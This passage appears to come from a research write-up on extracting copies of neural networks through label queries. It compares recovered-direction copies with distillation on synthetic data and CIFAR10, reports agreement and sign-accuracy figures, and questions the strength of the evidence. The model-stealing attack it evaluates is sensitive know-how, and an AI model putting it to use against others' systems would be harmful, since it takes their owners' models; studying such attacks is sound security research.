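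On the synthetic data, whose classes are easy to separate, a copy with barely half of the directions agreed with the original on every test input. Distillation did equally well. On CIFAR10, a copy with 97% of the directions agreed with the original on only 58.29% of images. Wrong signs are a likely reason, since only about 54% of the accepted directions, averaged over the layers, had the correct sign.

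Conversely, a copy with many wrong signs can still agree closely with the original. In 24 runs on synthetic data, Biswas and colleagues replaced the sign test that reads the original's weights with one that does not. The new test was correct in 46% of its decisions, yet the finished copies agreed with the originals on an average of 99.66% of inputs. Training the other parameters evidently compensated for the errors on these easy data.

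The combined copies' advantage of five to six points on CIFAR10 does not establish that recovered directions are worth the queries, because the two methods had unequal information, each figure comes from a single run, and the images used to measure agreement also helped decide when to stop training. In later tests on the synthetic networks, finding the intersection points used privileged information and 0.7 to 12 million label queries per run. The label-based stages that followed used at most 211,024 queries.
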